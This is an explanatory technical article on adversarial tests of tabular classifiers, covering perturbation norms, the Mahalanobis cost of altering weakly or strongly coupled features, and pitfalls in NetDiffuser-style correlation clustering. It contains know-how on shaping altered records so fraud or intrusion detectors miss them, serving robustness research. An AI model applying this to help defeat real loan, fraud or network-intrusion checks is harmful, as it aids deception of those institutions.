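# Choosing which features to change in adversarial tests of tabular models: grouping by correlation and the cost of small changes

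## Adversarial changes to a row of data

In tabular data, each row describes one case, such as a loan application, a patient or a network connection, and each column holds one attribute of every case. Machine-learning researchers call a column, or its value in one row, a feature. A classifier takes a row and returns a label, such as "approve" or "reject" for a loan application. An adversarial example is a row that somebody has deliberately altered so that the classifier mislabels it, and the perturbation is the difference between the altered row and the original.

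NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces such attacks back to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to studies of spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently showed how to find adversarial examples using a model's gradients. Most research since then has concerned images, and work on tables began later. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) systematically reviewed the field in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* and found 53 studies that introduced or applied attacks on tabular models. They credit a 2019 workshop paper with first drawing attention to the problem.

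*Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (Ballet, Renard and colleagues, 2019) describes a bank customer whose loan application a model would reject, and who fills in false information to get it approved. In an invented example, the applicant reports an income of $41,800 a year, 24 months in the current job, a mortgage debt of $90,000, a credit-card debt of $3,000, a total debt of $93,000 and an age of 37, and the model returns "reject". If the applicant changes the income to $42,400 and the time in the job to 26 months, and leaves everything else the same, the model returns "approve". The two new figures are false, so the applicant is no more likely to repay than before.

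### The attack as an optimisation

Write x for the original record, y for its correct label, f for the model and δ for the perturbation. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, give the standard form of the problem, which in this notation reads:

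maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ F

Here ε is the budget, the largest perturbation the tester allows, and F is the set of records the attacker could produce. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat this maximisation as the inner half of a larger problem. The outer half is setting the model's parameters during training so that even the worst allowed perturbation does little harm to its predictions.

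In a second form, the attacker looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. For tabular data, Ballet and colleagues minimise the perturbation's perceptibility, provided that the model returns the target label and x + δ stays in a set A of valid, coherent records. Tests with a fixed budget naturally report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked records that the model gets wrong, or robust accuracy, which is the model's accuracy under attack. Without a fixed budget, the natural result is how far each record had to move. Dyrmishi and colleagues warn that the success rate and robust accuracy sum to 1 only if the tester attacks records that the model originally classified correctly.

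The norm ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the perturbation δ. Carlini and Wagner (2016) set out the usual choices in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. L0 is the number of features that differ. L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of each feature's squared change. L-infinity is the largest change to any single feature.

The perturbation changes the loan record by $600 of income and 2 months of time in the job. The table below gives its norms in three sets of units, assuming that the standard deviations across all applicants are $20,000 for income and 50 months for time in the job.

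| Units | Change in income | Change in time in job | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars, months | 600 | 2 | 2 | 600.003 | 600 |
| Thousands of dollars, months | 0.6 | 2 | 2 | 2.09 | 2 |
| Standard deviations | 0.03 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Every line describes the same false entries on the form. The income change accounts for almost all of the L2 norm when income is measured in dollars, but the two extra months account for most of it when income is in thousands of dollars. Only the L0 norm stays the same. A budget such as ε = 0.3 is therefore meaningful only if the tester states how the columns were scaled.

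### Why the norms carry less meaning in a table

Images avoid most of this trouble because every pixel is the same kind of quantity on the same scale, which Carlini and Wagner run from 0 to 1. They rely on earlier work that treats the norms as reasonable approximations of human perception, though they grant that no norm is perfect. Anyone can also check an altered image by looking at it. Tabular features are "not interchangeable like pixels", as Ballet and colleagues put it, and spotting an alteration takes expert knowledge. In *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024) conclude that L2 and L-infinity are meaningful only when all features are numeric and share a common scale. They find L0 more useful because the number of altered attributes reflects what the alteration would take in practice.

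Standardising the columns puts them on a common scale but does not account for what they mean. An applicant can misstate income by a tenth of a standard deviation, but an age that the bank reads off an identity document is immutable, meaning that the assumed attacker cannot change it at all. L0 also ignores what a change means. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of an employment status that goes from "employed" to "unemployed". This changes only one feature, the smallest possible change under L0, but a model that then rejects the loan has not made a mistake.

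Categorical features cause the most visible failures. Most models need numbers, so a common encoding, one-hot, replaces a categorical feature with a set of columns in which exactly one holds 1 and the rest hold 0. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) ran HopSkipJump, an attack from the image literature that needs only the model's predicted labels, against a network-intrusion classifier with four features. The attack produced values as high as 247,739 in columns that should have held 0 or 1. It changed 81.8% of the 1,000 predictions. When they repaired the altered records by rounding integer features and keeping only one active category, the figure fell to 42.9%.

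Because of that drop, a tester who ran only the repaired image attack would have overestimated the model's robustness to valid records. The repair came after the attack had finished, so it could undo changes that the attack depended on. In the same experiment, A2PM, a method suited to tabular data, changed 89.2% of predictions.

An L-infinity budget can also have the opposite problem and leave categories unchanged. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) tested two gradient attacks with a budget of 0.3 on tables with one-hot columns and found that they could not change the categorical features examined. A 1 lowered by 0.3 becomes 0.7, which is still larger than a 0 raised to 0.3, so the record decodes to the same category.

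Kireev and colleagues doubt that imperceptibility is the right aim. They question whether a transaction of $201 is imperceptibly different from one of $200, or an iPhone from an Android phone. An attacker who raises the amount to $2,000 and still evades a fraud detector has succeeded, however visible the change. Kireev and colleagues would therefore replace the norm with the cost of making the change, in money where possible. Itzhakev and colleagues hold instead that an altered record must keep the natural relations between its features, because a defender could otherwise detect it. The two positions overlap, since Kireev and colleagues allow the risk of detection to count against the attacker's gain. How much that risk matters depends on whether anyone checks the records, so a test should state whether it assumes someone does.

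### Access, surrogates and two standard attacks

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and parameters. NIST says the main reason to make this strong assumption is to test the model in the worst case.

In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most submit records and read the outputs. Some of these attacks use the model's confidence scores, and others use only the predicted label.

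A surrogate model is a model that the attacker trains to stand in for a target model whose internals are hidden. The attacker runs a white-box attack on the surrogate and submits the resulting example to the target, hoping that it will cause an error there too.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each feature and, in a single step, moves every feature by ε in the direction that raises the loss: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

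Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind. If a step carries the record outside the budget, PGD moves it back to the nearest point inside.

On a diabetes table with 8 numeric features, He and colleagues found that FGSM and PGD each changed nearly all of them, between 7.4 and 7.6 on average. Goodfellow and colleagues explain why this approach works so well on images. In a linear model with n features and weights of average magnitude m, an FGSM step that changes each feature by ε shifts the output by εmn, so tiny changes to many features add up. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.5, the shift is 3.9 for an image of 784 pixels and 0.1 for a table of 20 columns. Other things being equal, an attack on a table has to change each column more, which makes the choice of columns matter more.

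Gradient attacks also can't be run directly on decision trees, which provide no gradient and make up many of the best tabular models. An attacker can instead use the gradients of a surrogate, a model trained to imitate the target. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, trained a small neural network to imitate the output probabilities of each target, ran a form of PGD on that network and tested the altered records on the target. The targets were XGBoost, which builds decision trees, and TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, two large pretrained models that read labelled example rows at prediction time. As a control, Nassiri and colleagues added random noise with the same L-infinity budget.

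On a table of botnet traffic, with a budget of half a standard deviation, the attack changed 64.7% of XGBoost's previously correct predictions and the noise changed 26.1%. The results for TabICL on a second traffic table show why the noise control is necessary. The attack beat noise by 35.1 percentage points at a budget of 0.05, but by only 0.6 points at 0.5, because noise alone then caused almost as many errors. The experiment does not show how many of the altered rows could be real traffic, since Nassiri and colleagues let the attack change every feature and enforced no rules between features.

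### How an anomaly detector flags a record

An anomaly detector is a separate model that flags records unlike the normal data. An isolation forest uses many random trees, each of which repeatedly splits the data at a random value of a random feature until the records are separated. A record that is isolated after few splits counts as anomalous. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a record and then reconstructs it. After training on normal data, it reconstructs normal records well, so a large error suggests an anomaly. Itzhakev and colleagues flag a record when its error exceeds the mean error on held-out normal records by more than two standard deviations. They expect isolation forests to catch distant outliers but to be less sensitive to subtle inconsistencies, such as two ordinary values that rarely occur together.

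### Correlation, rule and cause

Columns can depend on one another in ways that call for different treatment, as height, weight and body mass index (BMI) show. BMI is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, so a person who is 1.75 m tall and weighs 70 kg has a BMI of 22.9. If a tester raises the weight to 75 kg, the BMI has to change to 24.5. This is a hard rule, and BMI is a dependent feature because height and weight determine its value. A record with the new weight and the old BMI is invalid, however small the change.

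Height and weight are correlated because taller people tend to be heavier. Either column helps predict the other, but neither determines it exactly. For a person 1.75 m tall, a weight of 75 kg is common and 45 kg is rare, but both are possible. Breaking a correlation therefore makes a record less realistic, meaning less statistically plausible given the real data, but the record remains valid. None of the norms used to measure the size of a change accounts for this loss of realism.

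One attribute has a causal link to another if changing the first in the real world changes the second. Correlation is the same in both directions, but a causal link may run only one way. A child who grows taller also gets heavier, but an adult who gains 5 kg does not grow taller. Causal links matter to a tester when the assumed attacker changes the real attribute instead of just editing the file. A person who gains weight will have a higher BMI at the next measurement without further effort, whereas someone who types a false weight into a table must also change the BMI to match.

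Features can be linked by a formula without being strongly correlated. In a sample of adults, BMI can be almost uncorrelated with height, although it is calculated from height. A rule can also be checked only if the table contains every feature the rule uses. In the diabetes table, two attacks raised one patient's BMI to 59.85 and 67.10, which He and colleagues call unrealistic, but the table has no height or weight column to check these values against. The problem was clearer in their table of criminal defendants, where an attack lowered a man's age from 80 to 18 but left his age group at "Greater than 45".

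Columns in the loan record are linked in the same ways. Total debt is the sum of the mortgage and the credit-card debt, and income tends to rise with time in the job. Applicants also can't change their age. To find out how easily the model errs on records that could pass as genuine, a tester has to decide which columns to change, how many, and what to do with the columns linked to them.

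## Why changing a weakly coupled feature is harder to detect

A weakly coupled feature is one that the other features predict poorly. *NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) generates adversarial network-traffic records by changing only "relatively independent" features, which the researchers say keeps the change small and the record valid. They concede that one such feature, the minimum packet length, still influences the mean packet length, but argue that the dependence is too weak to matter. How far the argument holds depends on what the detector measures. For one common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, a few lines of algebra show why changing a weakly coupled feature is harder to detect.

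### The Mahalanobis distance of an altered record

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a record lies from the average record, allowing for the spread of each feature and the correlations between features. Write μ for the vector of feature means and S for the covariance matrix, which holds each feature's variance on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of features elsewhere. The squared distance is:

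D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)

If the features are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, this is the squared Euclidean distance from the mean. Otherwise, S⁻¹ gives differences more weight in directions where the data vary less. He et al. (2024) proposed using this distance to measure how far a tabular attack departs from the data.

Suppose that an attacker adds the same perturbation δ to every record. Multiplying out gives:

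D²(x + δ) = D²(x) + 2δᵀS⁻¹(x − μ) + δᵀS⁻¹δ

The average of x − μ over the data is zero, so the middle term disappears. Unaltered records with p features have an average squared distance of p, and the perturbation raises this to p + δᵀS⁻¹δ. We call the added amount, δᵀS⁻¹δ, the cost of the perturbation, meaning its cost in detectability.

This result doesn't require the data to follow a normal distribution, but it describes an average over records. For a single record, the middle term can be negative, for example when the change moves an outlying record closer to the mean. An attacker who picks a new δ for each record can exploit this.

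### The cost of changing one feature

When the attacker changes only feature i, by δᵢ, the cost is δᵢ² times the i-th diagonal entry of S⁻¹. Carter (2026), in *Parameterising Gaussian Graphical Models*, gives the meaning of that entry for Gaussian (normally distributed) data: it is 1 divided by the variance of feature i given all the other features. Hence:

cost = δᵢ² / Var(xᵢ | all other features)

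The conditional variance of feature i measures how much it varies among records that have the same values for all other features. If it is small, the other features nearly determine feature i, so even a slight change is easy to detect. For non-Gaussian data, the same formula holds with the conditional variance replaced by the error variance of the best linear prediction of feature i from the other features.

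Dividing a feature's total variance by its conditional variance gives the variance inflation factor (VIF), which statisticians use to diagnose correlated predictors in a regression. It equals 1/(1 − Rᵢ²), where Rᵢ² is the share of feature i's variance that a linear regression on the other features explains. With σᵢ for the feature's standard deviation, the cost becomes:

cost = (δᵢ/σᵢ)² × VIFᵢ

The first factor is the size of the change in standard deviations, which an L2 budget on standardised columns already limits. The VIF accounts for the coupling between features. It is 1 for a feature that the others do not help to predict, and it has no upper limit.

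The VIF stays modest until the coupling is strong. If a feature is predicted from only one other feature, a correlation of 0.5 gives a VIF of 1.33, a correlation of 0.9 gives 5.26 and a correlation of 0.99 gives 50.3. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) reports that the largest positive correlation in German Credit, a public table of loan applicants, is 0.62, between credit amount and repayment period. Considered alone, those two features each have a VIF of only 1.62.

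Pairwise correlations can also miss strong coupling. Suppose a table lists ten independent debts of equal variance and their total. The total has a correlation of only 0.32 with each debt, but the ten together determine it exactly, so its VIF is infinite. Selecting features by pairwise correlation, as Kumar and colleagues do, could therefore misclassify the total as weakly coupled.

### An example with three features

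Suppose three features each have a variance of 1. Features 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.95, and feature 3 is independent of both. Features 1 and 2 then each have a variance inflation factor (VIF) of 1/(1 − 0.95²) = 10.26, and feature 3 has a VIF of 1.

The last column of the table assumes Gaussian data and a detector that flags 5% of unaltered records. With three features, the detector flags any record whose squared distance is above 7.81.

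| Perturbation | L2 | Cost | Records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| Feature 3 up by 1 | 1 | 1 | 12% |
| Feature 1 up by 1 | 1 | 10.26 | 77% |
| Features 1 and 2 both up by 1 | 1.41 | 1.03 | 12% |
| Feature 1 up by 1, feature 2 down by 1 | 1.41 | 40 | over 99% |

Raising feature 1 alone is the same size of change as raising feature 3 alone under L0, L2 and L-infinity, but the detector catches the change to feature 1 more than six times as often. Given feature 2, feature 1 has a standard deviation of only 0.31, so raising it by 1 moves it more than three conditional standard deviations. Raising features 1 and 2 together is a larger change under L0 and L2, but it is almost as hard to detect as raising feature 3 alone.

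Shimono (2026), in *Reading Multiple Regression from an Ellipsoid Inscribed in the Unit Hypercube*, describes a geometry that makes this easier to picture. The perturbations with a cost of exactly 1 form an ellipsoid, which in the plane of features 1 and 2 is a long, thin ellipse. It extends 1.40 from the centre along the diagonal where both features rise, and 0.22 along the diagonal where one rises and the other falls. It extends 1/√VIF along the axis of a single feature, which is 0.31 for feature 1.

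The ellipsoid nevertheless extends to 1 in every feature, at the point given by that feature's column in the correlation matrix. For feature 1 the column is (1, 0.95, 0), so raising feature 1 by 1 and feature 2 by 0.95 has a cost of exactly 1, the same as raising feature 3 by 1. Changing a strongly coupled feature therefore has a high cost only if the features correlated with it stay fixed, which is why some methods change coupled features together.

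### The cost of moving a model's score

An attacker wants to change the model's output, and features differ in how much they affect it. Take a linear model with the score wᵀx, where w holds the weights, and suppose that the attacker has to raise the score by c. The cheapest perturbation and its cost are:

δ* = c·Sw / (wᵀSw), cost = c² / (wᵀSw)

At the minimum, the gradient of the cost, 2S⁻¹δ, must be proportional to w. So δ is proportional to Sw, and the required score change determines its length. The lowest possible cost is then the square of the required change divided by wᵀSw. Since wᵀSw is the variance of the score across the data, this cost is the square of the required change measured in standard deviations of the score. For a nonlinear model, the same result holds approximately for small changes, with the gradient of the score in place of w.

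The next table applies this to the three features, using a score change of 1 and two models that differ only in the sign of one weight. In an equal spread, every feature moves by one third in the direction that raises the score. FGSM takes the same kind of step.

| Perturbation | Cost with weights (1, 1, 1) | Cost with weights (1, −1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal spread over all features | 0.225 | 4.56 |
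| Feature 3 alone | 1 | 1 |
| Optimum | 0.204 | 0.909 |

With weights (1, 1, 1), the equal spread raises features 1 and 2 together, as they tend to move in the data, and its cost is within about 10% of the optimum. Changing only feature 3, the weakly coupled one, has more than four times the cost. With weights (1, −1, 1), the equal spread raises feature 1 and lowers feature 2, which goes against their correlation. Changing feature 3 alone now has a far lower cost than the equal spread, only 10% above the optimum. For these weights, the detector described above flags 40% of records under the equal spread, 12% when only feature 3 changes and 11% under the optimum.

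The second model relies on a contrast, the difference between two features that normally move together. Regression can easily produce such a model. In Shimono's example, two features have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and correlations of 0.7 and 0.2 with the target. Both correlations with the target are positive, but the standardised regression weights are 1.5 and −1. With the contrast, the model explains 85% of the target's variance, compared with 49% for the better feature alone.

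### What restricting the change gives up

Let A be the set of features that the attacker changes and B the set left alone. The cost of a perturbation confined to A depends on the conditional covariance of A given B:

S_A|B = S_AA − S_AB S_BB⁻¹ S_BA

Here S_AA is the block of S for the features in A, and the other blocks are defined the same way. The subtracted term removes the variation in A that is linearly predictable from B. The lowest cost of changing the score by c is then c² / (w_Aᵀ S_A|B w_A), where w_A holds the weights of the features in A. The denominator is the variance left in the score when the features in B are fixed.

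If a linear regression on the features in B, which are left unchanged, explains a share R² of the score's variance, the cost of the best restricted change is 1/(1 − R²) times that of the best unrestricted one. This ratio is never below 1, so restricting the change to weakly coupled features cannot beat the best change that takes covariance into account. The two costs are close when the features in B explain little of the score's variance. In the example, features 1 and 2 explain 80% of the variance of the first model's score but only 9% of the second's.

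| Features changed | Lowest cost with weights (1, 1, 1) | Lowest cost with weights (1, −1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.26 | 10.26 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.256 | 10 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.204 | 0.909 |

For the first model, features 1 and 2 are each a poor choice alone, but together they are a better choice than feature 3. A tester who ranks features by their individual VIFs would miss that pair.

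A version of the VIF for sets of features can show whether a set is uncoupled from the rest of the table. *Path Weights in Concentration Graphs* (2019) uses Fox and Monette's generalised inflation factor, which compares the determinants of the correlation matrices of a set A, the remaining features B, and both together. The factor is 1 for features 1 and 2 against feature 3, so the pair is uncoupled from feature 3, however strongly the two features depend on each other. It is 10.26 for features 1 and 3 against feature 2. But the factor doesn't take the model into account, so it is the same whether the pair's cost is 0.256 or 10.

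### Budgets shaped by the covariance

A tester can build the cost into the attack. Erdemir and colleagues replace the usual limit ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε with ‖Ωδ‖ₚ ≤ ε, where the matrix Ω sets how far the attack can change the input in each direction. If ΩᵀΩ = S⁻¹ and p = 2, the limit becomes δᵀS⁻¹δ ≤ ε², which caps the Mahalanobis cost. Under this limit, the attack can change a linear score by at most ε times the score's standard deviation.

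They also prove, for Gaussian data, that a tighter budget of this kind guarantees more plausible records. The proof evaluates the probability density at the perturbation itself, as though the original record lay at the mean. This leaves out the middle term of the expansion above, so the guarantee may not hold for a record that is already unusual.

Their attack is a variant of PGD that takes an ordinary gradient step and then, if the perturbation exceeds the budget, shortens it without changing its direction. When the attack starts from δ = 0 on a linear model, the perturbation stays parallel to w rather than turning towards the optimum, Sw. In the contrast example, it would keep the direction that costs 4.56 per unit of score. The budget correctly limits how detectable the perturbation is, but to find the strongest attack within it, a tester also has to multiply the gradient by S.

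Erdemir and colleagues used these perturbations to train models, not to evade anomaly detectors. They tested one set of models on malicious PDF files that an attack had altered directly by adding, removing and swapping objects. A model with standard training caught 11.1% of the altered files, one trained with an ordinary L2 budget caught 87.4%, and one trained with a budget shaped by the covariance of the harmless files caught 92.9%. The gain over the ordinary budget is modest but came without reducing accuracy on unaltered files. On a spam dataset, the average squared Mahalanobis distance of the perturbations was 2.1 with the ordinary budget and 1.28 with the covariance-shaped one. That difference is weaker evidence of realism, because the covariance-shaped budget directly limits that distance.

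An attack constrained by L2 distance can favour detectable changes. For Gaussian data, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) attributes a model's vulnerability to the mismatch between L2 distance and Mahalanobis distance. A model's output may change sharply along directions in which the data hardly vary, so a short step is enough to cause a wrong prediction. A detector based on the covariance is most sensitive in those same directions.

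Results in *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) fit this account. On Higgs, a table of 28 numeric features scaled to run from 0 to 1, attacks with an L-infinity budget moved records by an L2 distance of only 0.19 to 0.25, yet in most cases every perturbation exceeded the Mahalanobis threshold for an outlier. These figures do not isolate the effect of correlation, because a column with a few extreme values has a small standard deviation after such scaling, so even a small step in it can be many standard deviations.

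Outlier rates also depend on how the threshold is set. *TabAttackBench* correctly compares the unsquared distance with the square root of a chi-squared value. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) prints a rule that uses the chi-squared value itself. With eight dimensions, this puts the 95% threshold at 15.5 instead of 3.9. On a table of electricity prices, the first study reports outlier rates of 60% to 88% for FGSM and PGD, and the second reports 0%. The studies also scaled the data differently, so the threshold may not account for the whole gap, but the two sets of rates are not directly comparable.

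### Where the argument fails

The Mahalanobis distance accounts only for linear dependence. If a building uses the most electricity on very cold and very hot days, its consumption may be almost uncorrelated with temperature even though temperature largely determines it. The VIF of consumption would then be close to 1, and the formula would give a small distance for a change to consumption alone. An autoencoder that had learned this relationship could still flag the altered record.

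One response is to measure the distance after a neural network has re-encoded the records. He, Stevens and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, which learns a compressed representation whose values roughly follow a normal distribution. The quality of the measure then depends on how well the network represents the records. On the 1,000 rows of German Credit, the autoencoder restored only 74% of the categorical values correctly, so distances in its compressed space reflect the original records less accurately.

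Skewed data cause a different error, because the Mahalanobis distance treats equal deviations above and below the mean alike. Suppose that waiting times follow an exponential distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 1 hour. Waits of 2.5 hours and −0.5 hours have the same Mahalanobis distance, although about 8% of waits exceed 2.5 hours and none are negative. Skew also invalidates the chi-squared threshold, which assumes Gaussian data, but the formula for the average rise in distance still holds.

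Some detectors examine one column at a time, for instance by flagging any value more than three standard deviations from the column's mean. Such a detector treats raising feature 1 by one standard deviation the same as raising feature 3 by one standard deviation, so weak coupling gives the attacker no advantage. *TabAttackBench* includes a measure of this type, called sensitivity, which adds up the changes, measured in standard deviations. Raising either feature alone scores 1, while raising features 1 and 2 together scores 2, even though this joint change barely affects the Mahalanobis distance.

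S cannot be inverted when columns follow an exact rule, as when a table includes a total along with all its parts, or every column of a one-hot encoding, since those columns always sum to 1. Some software then substitutes a pseudo-inverse, which assigns a cost of zero to changes in directions in which the real data never vary. For example, raising a mortgage and a credit-card debt by $1,000 each while lowering their total by $1,000 would have a cost of zero, even though no change of the same size violates the rule more. A tester has to remove the redundant columns first and check the rules separately.

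Even when S can be inverted, a small sample distorts the costs. For Gaussian data with a known mean, Carter gives the average overestimate as a factor of n/(n − p − 1), where n is the number of rows and p the number of features. With 50 features, the estimated costs are on average about double their true values at 100 rows and about 5% too high at 1,000 rows. This factor is the same for every feature, so it does not change their order on average. Random error can still swap features whose VIFs are close, because with 100 rows each estimated single-feature cost has a standard deviation of about 21% of its average.

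A weakly coupled feature is also of little use to the attacker if the model gives little weight to it. In the three-feature example, suppose the weights are (1, −1, 0.1). Feature 3 alone then has to move by 10 standard deviations to raise the score by 1, at a cost of 100, compared with 9.1 for the optimal change to all three features. If its weight were zero, changing it would have no effect, and a test that altered only that feature would make the model look perfectly robust.

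## Grouping features by measured correlation

A tester who knows where every column comes from can list the dependent features by hand. This is slow for a wide, poorly documented table, so some methods estimate the groups from the data. For example, the feature categorisation algorithm in NetDiffuser takes a table in which each row describes a network flow, a series of packets between two machines. Kumar and colleagues call a feature "Relative" if it falls into a cluster with others and "Discrete" if it does not. "Discrete" here means weakly coupled, not categorical. NetDiffuser's attack perturbs only the Discrete features.

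The algorithm computes the correlation between every pair of features and converts it to a distance. It then builds a tree by repeatedly merging the closest features, and cuts the tree into clusters. A tester must make a choice at each step, and most of these choices can move a feature from one list to the other.

### Preparing the columns

Kumar and colleagues first removed columns that identify a flow, such as IP addresses, port numbers and timestamps, because these do not describe how the traffic behaves. They also removed features they call redundant from two of their three datasets.

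The correlation of a column that never varies is undefined, because the formula divides by a standard deviation of zero. *rCamInspector* (2025), a study of detecting spy cameras from their network traffic, found that only 62 of its 77 flow features varied. If the software replaces the undefined correlation with 0, a constant column appears independent of every other column and is selected for change. But any change to it would give a value that never occurs in the data.

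One-hot columns cause a similar error. If a yes/no feature becomes two columns, their correlation is −1. With three equally common categories, each pair of columns has a correlation of −0.5. A tester should therefore treat all the columns of one categorical feature as a single feature when grouping.

### Measuring dependence between two columns

NetDiffuser uses the Pearson correlation coefficient, which is the covariance of two columns divided by the product of their standard deviations:

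r = Cov(x, y) / (σₓσᵧ)

Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and does not depend on the units, but it measures only how closely the points follow a straight line. If a column's natural logarithm is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the column and its logarithm have a Pearson correlation of only 0.27, although each determines the other exactly.

Extreme values can also create a correlation. If two features are unrelated across 999 rows, adding one row in which both lie 50 standard deviations above their means raises their Pearson correlation from about 0 to about 0.71. Byte counts and durations often have a few enormous values, so both errors are realistic in traffic data.

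The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. It equals 1 for the column and its logarithm, and the extreme row barely affects it. But it misses a relationship that falls and then rises, as in the earlier example of temperature and electricity use.

Mutual information can detect a relationship of any shape between two features. It measures how much knowing one feature reduces the uncertainty about the other, and it is zero only when the two are independent. For Gaussian data it equals −½ ln(1 − r²), which gives 0.83 for a correlation of either 0.9 or −0.9. It has no upper limit for continuous features, so a tester has to rescale it before using it as a distance, and estimates from few rows are unreliable. *rCamInspector* uses mutual information between each feature and the label, which shows how useful the feature is to the classifier, but two features with similar scores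 need not depend on each other.

Categories have no natural order, so a Pearson correlation computed on categories numbered 1, 2, 3 depends on how they were numbered. Cramér's V avoids this by comparing the observed count of each pair of categories with the count expected if the two features were independent. For one categorical and one numeric feature, the correlation ratio gives the share of the numeric feature's variance that comes from differences between the category means.

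| Measure | Suitable columns | Range | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | Two numeric | −1 to 1 | Curved relationships |
| Spearman | Two numeric or ordered | −1 to 1 | Relationships that change direction |
| Mutual information | Any two | 0 upwards | Weak relationships, if there are few rows |
| Cramér's V | Two categorical | 0 to 1 | Weak relationships, if many categories are rare |
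| Correlation ratio | One categorical, one numeric | 0 to 1 | Categories that differ only in spread |

The best correlation measure depends on the detector. Pearson correlation suits a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, which uses the same covariances, but not an autoencoder that has learned curved relationships. A cautious tester can compute several measures and treat two features as linked if any measure is high.

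### Turning correlation into distance

Clustering needs a distance that is small for closely related features. NetDiffuser uses:

d = √(2(1 − r))

Van Dongen and Enright (2012), in *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations*, explain how to turn a correlation into a distance. Subtracting a column's mean and scaling the column to length 1 turns the feature into a point on a sphere, with one coordinate for each row of the table. The dot product of two such columns is their correlation, r, and the squared distance between them is 2 − 2r. The distance is 0 for a correlation of 1, about 1.414 for a correlation of 0, and 2 for a correlation of −1.

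*Pearson Distance is not a Distance* (2019) proves that the simpler 1 − r is not a true distance, because the route through a third feature can be shorter than the direct one. For example, if X and Z each have a correlation of 0.9 with Y and 0.7 with each other, the direct distance from X to Z under 1 − r is 0.3, but the route through Y is only 0.2. Under NetDiffuser's formula, the direct distance is 0.775 and the route through Y is 0.894. Both formulas rank pairs in the same order, so the choice affects only clustering methods that use the actual sizes of the distances.

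The sign of r matters more. NetDiffuser's formula puts two features with a correlation of −0.9 farther apart than two unrelated features, although each predicts the other as well as it would at 0.9. Van Dongen and Enright also describe distances that place strongly negative pairs close together, such as √(1 − r²). *Study of the Correlations Between Stocks of Different Markets* (2007) uses the same signed formula as NetDiffuser and credits it to the physicist Rosario Mantegna. But in a preprint of *Hierarchical Structure in Financial Markets*, Mantegna used 1 − r², which treats two mirror-image price series as identical.

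The sign of a correlation doesn't matter to a tester grouping features, because the variance inflation factor (VIF) for a pair of features depends only on r². A portfolio manager, by contrast, may have good reason to separate shares that move in opposite directions.

For example, a dataset might have six features, A to F. A, B and C have correlations of 0.9 with one another, D and E have a correlation of −0.9, and every other pair has a correlation of 0.

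| Pair | Correlation | Signed distance, from r | Unsigned distance, from the absolute value of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B, A–C, B–C | 0.9 | 0.447 | 0.447 |
| D–E | −0.9 | 1.949 | 0.447 |
| All others | 0 | 1.414 | 1.414 |

With the signed distance, D and E are the least likely of all pairs to share a cluster. They end up unclustered along with F, so NetDiffuser's rule would label all three weakly coupled. Replacing r with |r| puts D and E in the same cluster and leaves only F unclustered.

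NSL-KDD, an older intrusion-detection dataset, has one feature for the rate of connections to the same service and another for the rate to different services. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley et al., 2020) gives these two as an example of features that are derivatives or direct inverses of one another. Kumar and colleagues cite that study as their reason for using Pearson correlation, but Sheatsley and colleagues took absolute values before averaging the coefficients.

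The sign of the correlation matters more in some tables than in others. Across the 62 features in *rCamInspector*, correlations ran from −0.65 to 0.9999. A correlation of −0.65 on its own gives a VIF of only 1.73, so the signed distance would not have missed any strongly coupled pair there. Still, using |r| has no drawback and removes the risk of missing such a pair.

### Merging features into a tree

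Agglomerative clustering starts with every feature in its own cluster. It merges the two closest clusters, recalculates the distances and repeats until one cluster remains. A tree called a dendrogram records these merges, and the height of each join is the distance between the two clusters it merged.

The linkage rule defines the distance between two clusters when at least one has several members. The documentation of SciPy's *linkage* function, which many Python users rely on, lists the main rules:

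- Single linkage takes the smallest distance between a member of one cluster and a member of the other.
- Complete linkage takes the largest such distance.
- Average linkage takes the mean over all such pairs.
- Ward linkage merges the pair of clusters that least increases the squared distances between features and their cluster centres.

The linkage rule can decide whether a feature ends up alone. In the example of X, Y and Z, with correlations of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, if X and Y merge first at a height of 0.447, Z joins them at 0.447 under single linkage, 0.611 under average, 0.683 under Ward and 0.775 under complete linkage. If the tester cuts the tree at 0.5, Z belongs to the cluster under single linkage and stands alone under the other three. Z is not weakly coupled to X and Y even when it stands alone, since its VIF is 7.9.

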